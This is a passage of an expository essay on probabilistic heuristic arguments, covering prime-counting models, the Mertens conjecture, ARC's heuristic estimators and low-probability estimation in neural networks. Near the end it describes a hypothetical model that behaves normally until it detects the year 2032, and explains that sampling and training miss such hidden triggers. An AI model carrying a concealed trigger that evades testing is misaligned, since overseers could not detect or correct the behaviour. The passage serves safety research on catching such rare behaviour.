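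This warning was available by 1896, when the proof of the prime number theorem fixed the true density at 1/log x. The disagreement with that density showed that an assumption was wrong, but not where else the error would matter. Nobody connected the 12 per cent error to short intervals until 89 years later, when it reappeared in Maier's theorem.

Christiano and colleagues give an example from outside number theory, in which n points are joined by one-way links, each with a weight. A closed route that visits every point exactly once has a weight equal to the product of its links' weights, and the problem is to find the total weight of all (n − 1)! such routes. A crude estimate multiplies (n − 1)! by the nth power of the average link weight.

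Every route leaves each point once, so we can get a better estimate by averaging the weights of the links leaving each point and multiplying these averages together. Every route also enters each point once, so we could use the links entering each point instead. The two estimates can differ widely. If no link enters one of the points, the second estimate is zero, which is correct, while the first may be large.

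The disagreement between the two derivations led Christiano and colleagues to combine them. They drew links at random, in proportion to their weights, and treated "one link leaves each point" and "one link enters each point" as independent conditions. Comparison with data showed that the combined estimate was often better than either, but worse than the crude one when a few links had very large weights. In those cases the draw often picks the same link twice, so both conditions fail together. Assuming independence only for draws without repeats largely solved the problem.

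### Counts that disagree with the estimate

A false independence assumption is easiest to detect from data when the estimate is far off and the count is large. Below 10^8 there are about 107,000 more twin primes than the Cramér model predicts. The model's standard deviation for this count is about 600, so chance cannot explain the excess. For a³ + b³ = c³, the naive count predicted three solutions up to a million and there are none, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. This is far weaker evidence, even though the estimate is proportionally much further from the truth than the one for twin primes.

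### Corrections that do not settle

For twin primes, the correction from small primes quickly settles near 1.32. For n² + 1, the correction fluctuates more: it is 1.44 with primes up to 11 included, 1.24 with primes up to 17 and 1.37 with primes up to 23, before settling at 1.3728. For n⁴ + 4, it keeps falling towards zero.

A product that drifts slowly to zero can look much like one that converges slowly, but we can tell them apart by checking the rate of decay. If a polynomial splits into r different factors, the product over primes up to z shrinks in proportion to 1/(log z)^(r−1). For n⁴ + 4, multiplying the product by log z gives about 1.1 whether z is 100, 10,000 or a million, which points to two factors even if we don't know what they are.

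This test misses Swan's polynomial over the field of two elements, because every factor in its product is exactly 1. It also misses Maier's effect, which comes from many primes acting together at particular places.

### Symmetries and motions that persist

An identity that turns one solution into another is a reason to recheck an estimate, though its effect can range from a small correction to ruling out solutions entirely. For Fermat's equation, allowing for common factors lowers the expected number of solutions by only about 40 per cent, but the identity for cubes leads to a proof that the cubic case has no solutions.

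Christiano and colleagues describe a similar failure on a frictionless pool table. Fifteen balls start in the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. If we treat the balls as independent, their tendency to be on the left decays exponentially. But if every ball moves almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, in its own lane, none collide and they all stay on the left. The probability that this lasts for t seconds is of order 1/t^15, which eventually exceeds any exponentially decaying quantity.

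At 100 seconds, 1/t^15 is 10^(−30), so no simulation would produce this case. We can find it only by asking which motions would persist.

### The Mertens conjecture

Data can also support a false claim for a very long time. The Möbius function μ(n) is 1 if the whole number n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 otherwise. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for n up to x. For n up to 10, μ(n) is 1 at 1, 6 and 10, and −1 at 2, 3, 5 and 7, so M(10) = 3 − 4 = −1.

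The Mertens conjecture is that |M(x)| < √x for every x > 1. Odlyzko and te Riele (1985), in *Disproof of the Mertens conjecture*, trace it to an 1885 letter in which Thomas Stieltjes claimed to have proved that M(x)/√x stays between two fixed bounds, probably 1 and −1. He never published a proof. In 1897, Franz Mertens published a 50-page table up to 10,000 and called the inequality "very probable".

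Robert von Sterneck extended the calculations to five million and proposed the stronger bound √x/2 on |M(x)| for x above 200, which he called "extremely probable". The bound first fails at x = 7,725,038,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and √x/2 is about 43,946.1. In all calculations up to 1985, |M(x)| stayed below 0.6√x for every x above 200.

A random model in which a coin toss decides whether each non-zero value of μ is 1 or −1 suggested the opposite. About 61 per cent of numbers have a non-zero value, so M(x) would have a standard deviation of about 0.78√x and would lie outside ±√x about a fifth of the time. I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse conjectured in 1968 that the largest values of |M(x)| grow like 1.10√(x log log x), as they would for coin tosses. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x.

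The tables that supported the Mertens conjecture were therefore also evidence against the random model. Odlyzko and te Riele explain that the zeta zeros control M(x), as they do the count of primes. M(x)/√x is essentially a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros, and its typical size is only about 0.17. The random model correctly implied that the conjecture is false, but it overestimated the typical size of M(x) by a factor of more than four.

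Albert Ingham gave a better reason for doubt in 1942. The heights of the waves have an infinite sum, so M(x)/√x would exceed every bound if enough waves could peak together. They could if the imaginary parts γ of the zeros were unrelated, in the sense Rubinstein and Sarnak later assumed. Most experts saw no reason to expect any relations, so they came to doubt the conjecture despite the tables. They were also presuming independence, but of the zeros rather than the signs.

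Odlyzko and te Riele selected 70 waves whose heights add up to 1.079. They needed a value of log x at which nearly all of these waves peak. If the waves behave randomly, log x must reach about 10^70 before every wave is within a twentieth of a cycle of its peak, which is far too large to find by trial and error. They instead used a new algorithm by Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, which finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

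The algorithm found a point where log x is about 3.2 × 10^64 and a weighted average of the waves is below −1.009, so some of the averaged values must be that low too. The waves repeatedly return close to the same positions, so M(x) falls below −√x infinitely often. Another solution showed that M(x) also exceeds 1.06√x infinitely often.

The proof gives no specific counterexample, and Odlyzko and te Riele suspected that there are none below 10^20, or perhaps even 10^30. M(x)/√x must reach about six times its typical size to break the bound, so billions of successful checks gave little evidence about whether it ever would.

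### How often do such arguments work?

Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing probabilistic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. The Cramér model supports about 30 per cent, and counts of the kind used for Fermat's equation support about 6 per cent. They thought an expert could find arguments for more than 90 per cent.

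They warn against taking these figures too seriously. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could not rule out their own bias or measure how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion. The problems are also unsolved, so the survey shows how widely such arguments apply but not how often they are right. Measuring accuracy would require a sample of settled problems, with arguments written by people who did not know the answers.

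### The no-coincidence principle

Searching for an overlooked dependence might be hopeless if an estimate could fail for no reason. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, proposes the no-coincidence principle, that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. He uses it to explain why mathematicians believe that the digits 0 to 9 are equally common in π in the long run. A bias would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would already produce a visible bias in the first million digits.

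The reason need not make a pattern continue. The number e^(π√163) begins

262537412640768743.999999999999

and it would be natural to guess that it is a whole number. However, the next digits are 25. Gowers explains that the number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms, which accounts both for the nines and for why they stop.

Christiano and colleagues also predict that every regularity mathematicians observe will eventually get at least a heuristic explanation. Their test case is Chebyshev's bias towards primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. (A footnote in their paper wrongly gives the bias as towards 1.) They believe mathematicians explained the bias only many decades after Chebyshev noticed it, but they think a thorough investigation today would usually explain a new regularity within months or years.

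Chebyshev's bias passes the test, but it is one case, chosen after its explanation was known. Christiano and colleagues reply that unexplained regularities are interesting and so unlikely to be forgotten. That seems right for regularities people have noticed, but it does not cover regularities nobody has noticed.

Other writers are more sceptical about the principle. *Opinion 90* calls it an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* argues that some combinations of mathematical facts have no common explanation and are therefore true coincidences.

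Christiano and colleagues' own best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as the standard axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would. Yet no contradiction is known, possibly because the axioms describe sets built up in stages from simpler ones. Christiano and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge this argument without a clearer definition of a heuristic explanation.

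### A version for circuits

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, has tried to make the principle precise. Its hope of explaining the behaviour of trained neural networks rests partly on the belief that surprising structure always has an explanation. The center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

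Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, running in polynomial time (its running time is at most a fixed power of the input size), which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
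- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit rearranged all its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none would be about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445). If a circuit has no such cases (property P), that therefore seems to need an explanation. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the final zeros into ones.

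An earlier version concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed as a test of the principle because many random circuits are constant anyway, and because V could try a few inputs without any advice. In a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a researcher describes an even simpler version, about graphs with far too many triangles. That version is provably true but was too simple to be interesting.

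The 99 per cent figure matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a search problem of a very broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

The weaker conjecture has to let V accept some circuits that lack property P. For instance, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the others with no visible pattern. By the same reasoning as before, it has P with probability about 1/e. V must accept such circuits when they have P, so it will probably also accept similar ones that do not.

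So far there is little direct evidence. Neyman, who works at the center, reports that in experiments the small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Neyman points out that a disproof could show that every possible V misses some circuit, without producing a particular inexplicable one. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions.

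### Measuring how much is left to explain

An explanation can be so complicated that it explains nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a way to check for this, based on the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once we have it

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. Each choice in the explanation that could equally well have gone either way counts as one bit.

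The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate joins them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What we have noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
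| Also, each AND in one half has an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. With all three observations, we can see that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one of them is always true, which fully explains the result. Checking all 256 cases would also prove the result, but their agreement would still look like a coincidence.

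The third row shows how a step-by-step search can miss a useful pattern. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so it looks almost useless until we notice the AND and OR gates too.

### When nothing looks surprising

The same measure works well for the Cramér model's crudest error. The model predicts about 333,500 pairs n, n + 1 below 10^8 that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2, 3. Under the model, that result has a surprise of about 480,000 bits. All of this surprise disappears once we take into account that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

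For cubes, the surprise is too small to reveal that the estimate is completely wrong. Finding no solutions when we expected three has a surprise of only 4.3 bits, fewer than it would take to write down the identity that explains it. Each tenfold increase in the range adds about 0.6 expected solutions, so we would have to search to around 10^24 for the surprise to reach 20 bits, or one chance in a million.

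A hidden correlation surprises no one until someone looks where its effect is visible. Surprise accounting compares explanations of a regularity we have already found, and the no-coincidence principle implies that the regularity has a reason, but neither helps us decide where to look. Maier's irregularities, for example, are too rare to show up in a random sample of intervals and too small to stand out in tables of primes.

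Maier found intervals where the Cramér model fails by working out where divisibility by small primes, which the model ignores, would most affect the count of primes. This kind of search requires knowing which structure the model omits and where its effect would show, but it doesn't require surprising data.

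## Can the revision of such estimates be reduced to rules?

Number theorists corrected the Cramér model case by case, whenever someone noticed a link between events that the model treats as independent. Terence Tao stated the practice behind these corrections as two rules in *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture* (Tao, 2012). The basic rule is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. The advanced rule is to treat events with an obvious link, but no further suspected link, as conditionally independent, meaning independent once we fix the data that cause the obvious link.

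*steelmanning heuristic arguments* gives a small example. A random whole number is a multiple of 4 with probability 1/4 and a multiple of 6 with probability 1/6. The basic rule multiplies these to estimate a probability of 1/24 that it is a multiple of both. But all multiples of 4 or 6 are even. Half of all whole numbers are even, and among these, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6. Treating the two properties as independent among even numbers gives 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct.

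The correction for twin primes follows the advanced rule. Above 3, n and n + 2 can both be prime only if n leaves remainder 5 on division by 6, which is true of one number in six. Numbers coprime to 6 are prime with probability 3/log x instead of 1/log x. If we now treat n and n + 2 as independent, the probability that both are prime is

(1/6) · (3/log x)² = 1.5/(log x)²

Continuing through all the primes changes the 1.5 to 1.3203, the value of the singular series. The Granville model follows the same rule, since it fixes the remainders for all small primes before making any independent choices.

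Both rules depend on which links seem obvious and which ones anybody suspects, so whoever applies them must still do the hardest part. A mathematician who followed them carefully in 1980 would still have trusted the Cramér model in short intervals. The advanced rule also doesn't specify how much data to fix. Fixing the remainders for every prime up to √x determines exactly which numbers are prime and leaves nothing to estimate.

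### What a heuristic estimator would do

Christiano and colleagues ask whether a computer program could apply Tao's rules as they stand, much as a proof checker applies the rules of logic.

A proof checker receives a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would receive a quantity Y, written as a formal expression, and a set Π of formal arguments, which it would not have to find itself. It would have to return a number, G(Y | Π), as its best guess given those arguments, even when Π is empty. A single proof settles a question, but one heuristic argument can overturn another, so the estimator needs a set of them.

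*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Given no arguments, a heuristic estimator should count each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and estimate Y as 20 · 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate should equal the true sum, 78.

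Such an estimate can miss by chance or because it leaves out a link that someone finds later. Twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 illustrate both. The uncorrected estimate is about one pair, so finding none or two would be unremarkable. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If the average were one, there would be four or more pairs about 2 per cent of the time. The singular series and a more exact density raise the average to 1.56, and the probability of four or more to 7 per cent. The 2 per cent figure accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the average needs correcting.

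Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- Estimates respect proofs. Anyone with a proof that Y ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y from being negative, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change an estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
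- If no argument links X and Y, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it links two quantities.

It is easy to write a program that gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

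An estimator should also reject misleading arguments. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin tosses, the probability that some 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. A valid argument that changed this figure by even 2^(−128) would be a major discovery in code-breaking, so an argument that appears to do so is far more likely to be spurious. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the estimator to stay close to a well-founded estimate even when someone adds misleading arguments. They planned to keep many test cases private, since anyone could write the answers to published cases into the program.

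### Why not just use random models?

A random model such as Cramér's already turns a question into a calculation. Christiano and colleagues find this approach unsatisfying, partly because each model covers a narrow range of questions. A general method would need a long list of models as axioms, and they would rather derive the models from simpler principles. Arguments about SHA-256 or colliding pool balls don't use a model of this kind.

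Deciding where a model applies also takes informal judgment, and for the Cramér model that judgment was wrong about both short intervals and long ranges. Corrections also have to come from outside the model. Its estimate for twin primes is too low and must be multiplied by 1.32, a factor that can't be derived from the model itself.

One way to automate the corrections would be to let anyone prove a property of the primes, and then keep only the random sets that have it. For example, proving that no prime above 2 is even would remove the false prediction about n and n + 1. However, Christiano and colleagues warn in a footnote that this rule would let us derive any conclusion. They don't give an example, but it is easy to construct one. Take the following property of a set:

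Either its members from 3 to 100 are exactly 3, 5, 7, 11, ..., 97, or 100 is a member.

The primes have this property because the first alternative is true of them. In the Cramér model, the first alternative has a probability below 10^(−20), while 100 is a member with probability 0.22. If we keep only the random sets with the property, 100 belongs to practically all of them, so the "corrected" model predicts that 100 is prime.

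The same trick works for claims that are harder to check. The first alternative could list the primes up to 10^9, and the second could be that no two members between 10^8 and 10^9 differ by 2. The model would then predict no twin primes in that range, which contains about three million pairs.

Tao's advanced rule seems to exclude this property, because it fixes only data that cause a link, and an artificial either–or statement doesn't cause anything. But without a definition of "cause", a program could not distinguish this property from the fact that primes above 2 are odd.

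### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits as a simpler place to look for rules. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In their example, two AND gates share an input, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, combines their results. The following wiring, with input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, gives the values they report:

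- The first AND gate combines OR(z₁, z₂) with XOR(z₁, z₃).
- The second AND gate combines OR(z₂, z₃) with XOR(z₁, z₃).
- The output is the XOR of the two AND gates.

Now treat the inputs to every gate as independent. Each OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4 and XOR(z₁, z₃) does so with probability 1/2, so each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. The final XOR needs one AND gate to output 1 and the other 0, which gives

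(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64

The true value is 16/64, because the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001.

The 3/8 for each AND gate is correct, so the whole error comes from the probability b that both output 1. The probability that exactly one outputs 1 is 48/64 − 2b. Assuming independence gives b = 9/64, but the true value is 16/64. An estimator that also tracked b correctly would get the right answer. We can work out b by noticing three links.

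| Links taken into account | Both AND gates output 1 | Estimate for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 30/64 |
| Both AND gates use XOR(z₁, z₃) | 18/64 | 12/64 |
| Also, both OR gates use z₂ | 20/64 | 8/64 |
| Also, z₁ and z₃ are opposite whenever XOR(z₁, z₃) is 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 |

For the second row, both AND gates can output 1 only when the shared XOR gate does, which has probability 1/2. Both OR gates must then output 1, and treating them as independent gives 1/2 · 3/4 · 3/4 = 18/64. For the third row, both OR gates output 1 if z₂ is 1. If z₂ is 0, each outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so treating them as independent in that case gives 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 20/64. But when z₂ is 0, the OR gates copy z₁ and z₃, which are opposite, so they can't both output 1. This leaves 1/2 · 1/2 = 16/64.

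Christiano and colleagues did find an estimator, cumulant propagation, that takes advice about which correlations to track. It has all six properties except respect for proofs, since it can return a negative estimate for the average of a square.

For a circuit this small, we could try all eight inputs. Random sampling would work for many larger circuits, but not for very rare outputs. Distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from 2^(−512) would take about 2^256 samples. Sampling also doesn't explain the result, and Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that works from the circuit's structure.

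An estimator is called deductive if it revises an estimate only by what the calculations directly imply. Suppose Y is the sum of 2^256 values, each with an estimate of 0, and someone calculates a thousand of them and finds that each is 7. A sampling method would conclude that most of the other values are probably 7 too. A deductive estimator would raise its estimate of Y by only 7,000, the sum of the thousand calculated values.

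### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

When we noticed that both OR gates in the circuit use z₂, our estimate moved from 12/64 to 8/64, further from the true 16/64, even though the observation was correct and we used it correctly. Similarly, calculating the first square root moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, when the true sum was 78.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sum A + B + C, where each term is 1 or −1 and we know nothing else. The estimate is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the revision has increased the error from 1 to 2.

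This is bad luck, and the proof usually helps. Once we know that A is 1, B and C have four equally likely combinations. The error shrinks by 1 in three of them and grows by 1 in the other, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. An improvement could be guaranteed every time only if B and C were already known, so Christiano and colleagues do not require steady improvement.

Deliberately selecting which terms to reveal distorts an estimate more than bad luck does. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 55 equal to 1 and 45 equal to −1, so the total is 10. Someone who reveals only the negative terms can bring the estimate down to −45, even if every calculation is correct.

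Adding more arguments doesn't always help. Take the infinite sum

f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + ...

where each f(n) is 1 or −1 with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum is finite with probability one and has a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, as do the negative ones. Revealing roughly the first 200 positive terms would raise the estimate to about 10, and revealing more would raise it as far as we like. Someone else could then bring it down again with negative terms, and the estimate need never settle.

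The same thing can happen with corrections for small primes. For primes of the form n² + 1, the correction settles if we include all the primes in order of size. But if we include only those that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, which all raise the estimate, the correction reaches about 4.3 for primes up to a million and grows without limit, even though every factor is correct. For twin primes, the factors approach 1 much faster, so the correction stays between about 0.66 and 2 whichever primes we include.

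Number theorists avoid the problem by including every prime up to some bound. A heuristic estimator cannot enforce this rule, because the rule governs which arguments are chosen, and the estimator uses only the arguments it is given.

Christiano and colleagues show that two people arguing for opposite conclusions can also fail to keep each other in check. Suppose f(n) is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so that it still averages zero. One debater reveals the 2s in order and the other reveals the −1s. Each 2 is twice as large as the −1 it is paired with, but lies about twice as far along. Since each f(n) is divided by n^(2/3), doubling n shrinks a term by a factor of less than 2. The ith pair of arguments therefore adds about 0.2/i^(2/3), and these amounts add up to infinity.

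The estimate may never settle, even if we prove a bound on the answer. If we cut off the original sum at −1 and 1, selected terms can bring the running total below −100, which makes −1 almost certain, then above 100, which makes 1 almost certain, and so on forever.

To correct for selection, we would have to know how someone chose the arguments. If a person looked for the strongest case for a high value and found only a weak one, that is evidence for a low value. The estimator's definition doesn't allow such reasoning. Christiano and colleagues think this problem affects only badly behaved quantities like these sums. They say that if selected arguments could also stop ordinary estimates from settling, it would call their whole project into question.

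### Errors that an estimator could predict

The original six properties don't narrow the search enough, partly because two of them are informal. The 2024 paper tries to add another, the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This principle comes from ordinary probability, where you should raise your estimate today if you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise it on average.

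The simplest version, iterated estimation, concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ contained in it. It requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square root example, after seeing only the first digit, the estimator should predict that its estimate after seeing two digits will be 90.5, the same as its present estimate. A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires that the estimate of one quantity not help predict the error in the estimate of another. If it did, the estimator could use it to reduce that error.

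An estimator could meet these conditions by recognising any question about its own later estimate and returning its present one, without reasoning any better about anything else. The conditions are also awkward to use in a search for an estimator. They involve its estimates of its own output, so we would need its code before we could work out what they require.

Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the outer estimate with a real average over a chosen collection of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − f(Y)) · X is zero. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with average zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so it is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would correct this. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of several known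 quantities, gives an estimate that is accurate with respect to all of them.

The 2024 paper tried this on the expected product of n jointly normal random variables with mean zero. To calculate it exactly, we take every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up the products. Four variables can be paired in three ways and 20 variables in 654,729,075 ways, so for larger n we can only hope to calculate parts of the sum.

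Suppose two arguments each supply a partial sum over N of these pairings. If the sums share no pairings, we should add them. If they share m pairings, adding them would count those twice. Assuming the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, regression instead multiplies each sum by N/(N + m) before adding them. We therefore need to know m to merge the two arguments.

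The barrier is that finding how much two partial sums overlap can be extremely hard, even when both are easy to calculate. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the regression weights is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They conjecture that no other accurate way of merging the arguments is efficient either. We could estimate the overlap by sampling, but the number of samples needed for usable weights can grow exponentially. Whether some other approximate method works is still open.

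Accuracy can also favour a worse answer. The permanent of a square table of numbers adds up, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, the product of the chosen entries. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. We can estimate it in three ways:

- from the row totals, as (a + b)(c + d)/2;
- from the column totals, as (a + c)(b + d)/2;
- from the grand total, as (a + b + c + d)²/8.

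If the entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, regression gives a merged estimate of 0.8 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.4 times the grand-total estimate. When a is 1 and the other entries are 0, the merged estimate is −0.05, although a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

For such tables, it seems more natural to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate. This gives the correct answer of 0 in this example, and it never gives a negative answer when all the entries are positive. However, the Alignment Research Center reports that this estimate is not accurate over any natural collection of tables. It seems wrong to use a test that rejects this estimate in favour of the regression.

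Christiano and colleagues kept the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but gave up on using accuracy to make it precise. ARC says that linearity and respect for proofs have held up as requirements, although some unreasonable estimators satisfy both. It hoped that a good formal version of unpredictable errors would rule those estimators out, but had not found one. When the paper appeared in October 2024, no known estimator met all the requirements, and ARC had turned mainly to modelling the values inside neural networks.

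In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a logical inductor, a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by fixed rules. It compares many methods of prediction and gives more weight to those that have done well on statements since proved or disproved. The argument from the density of primes would raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture only after arguments of that kind had succeeded on other questions.

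## Do the same failures threaten estimates about trained neural networks?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, come from training. Estimating its behaviour from the weights requires assuming independence, much as estimating counts of primes does. These assumptions have worked well for wide networks with random weights. But training creates dependencies between the parts of a network, and nobody has a general method for finding them.

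### Why sampling misses rare behaviour

People usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 runs will show no cases 99 per cent of the time. They would almost certainly show none if the probability were one in a billion. But a system that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand cases at the first rate and about one at the second.

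Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Low probability estimation in language models* defines low probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a network's output has some property, even when the property is too rare for sampling to detect. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that reveal such a date may be extremely rare in testing but common later.

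Training has the same limitation, because it also relies on samples. If a dangerous event never occurs during training, training never penalizes the network for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to train networks to minimize an estimate of the event's probability instead.

Importance sampling can sometimes help. It draws unusual inputs more often than they naturally occur, then gives each one less weight. In Wu and Hilton's tests on language models with one to four layers, it beat a method that extrapolated from the networks' internal values. But it still has to sample inputs that produce the event, and if a trigger is well hidden, nobody may know which inputs those are.

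### Carrying averages through a network

ARC's recent work concerns multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies an activation function to it. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The sums in the first layer are then exactly normal. If a normal sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output of its neuron is

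μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. Mean propagation applies this formula layer by layer:

1. Find the mean of each weighted sum by adding up the means of the previous outputs, multiplied by their weights. This step is exact.
2. Estimate the variance of the sum by adding up the variances, multiplied by the squares of the weights. This is right only if the outputs are uncorrelated.
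3. Treat the sum as normal, and calculate the mean and variance of the neuron's output.
4. Move to the next layer.

Covariance propagation improves the second step by also tracking the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The third step still assumes that the sums are normal, and cumulant propagation corrects for this. Cumulants are statistics of increasing order, starting with means and covariances. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of order three and above are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

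A network with one normally distributed input X shows the effect of each refinement. Its first layer has two neurons, A = ReLU(X) and B = ReLU(−X), which are strongly dependent because at most one can be positive at a time. The next layer computes ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(A + B). Since A − B = X and A + B = |X|, we can calculate the exact averages of both outputs.

| What we track | Estimated average of ReLU(A − B) | Estimated average of ReLU(A + B) |
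|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Covariances as well | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Third cumulants as well | 0.399 | 0.802 |
| True average | 0.399 | 0.798 |

Covariances are enough for the first neuron because A − B is normal. For the second, the estimate is still 3 per cent too high, because a normal distribution with the right mean and variance would fall below zero 9 per cent of the time, whereas |X| is never negative. Including the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, reduces the error to about half a per cent.

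### Links that no pair reveals

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and let z₃ = z₁z₂. Any two of the three are independent. For example, z₁z₃ equals z₂, which averages 0. The means and covariances are therefore the same as for three independent signs, so covariance propagation would predict that z₁z₂z₃ averages 0. But z₁z₂z₃ = (z₁z₂)², which is always 1.

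The third cumulant of the three signs is 1, so an estimator that tracks it gets the right answer. But the same problem can arise at any order. If there are ten signs and the last is the product of the other nine, any nine of them are independent, and only a tenth-order cumulant detects the dependence. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, about 2.8 million triples and about 2.8 × 10^17 groups of ten. An estimator could not track a cumulant for every group, so it would need a way to select the ones that matter.

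The whole numbers contain a similar pattern. The Liouville function λ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. Multiplying two numbers combines their prime factors, so λ(mn) = λ(m)λ(n). If we pick two large numbers m and n at random, any two of λ(m), λ(n) and λ(mn) are almost uncorrelated, but the product of all three is always 1.

### Results for random networks

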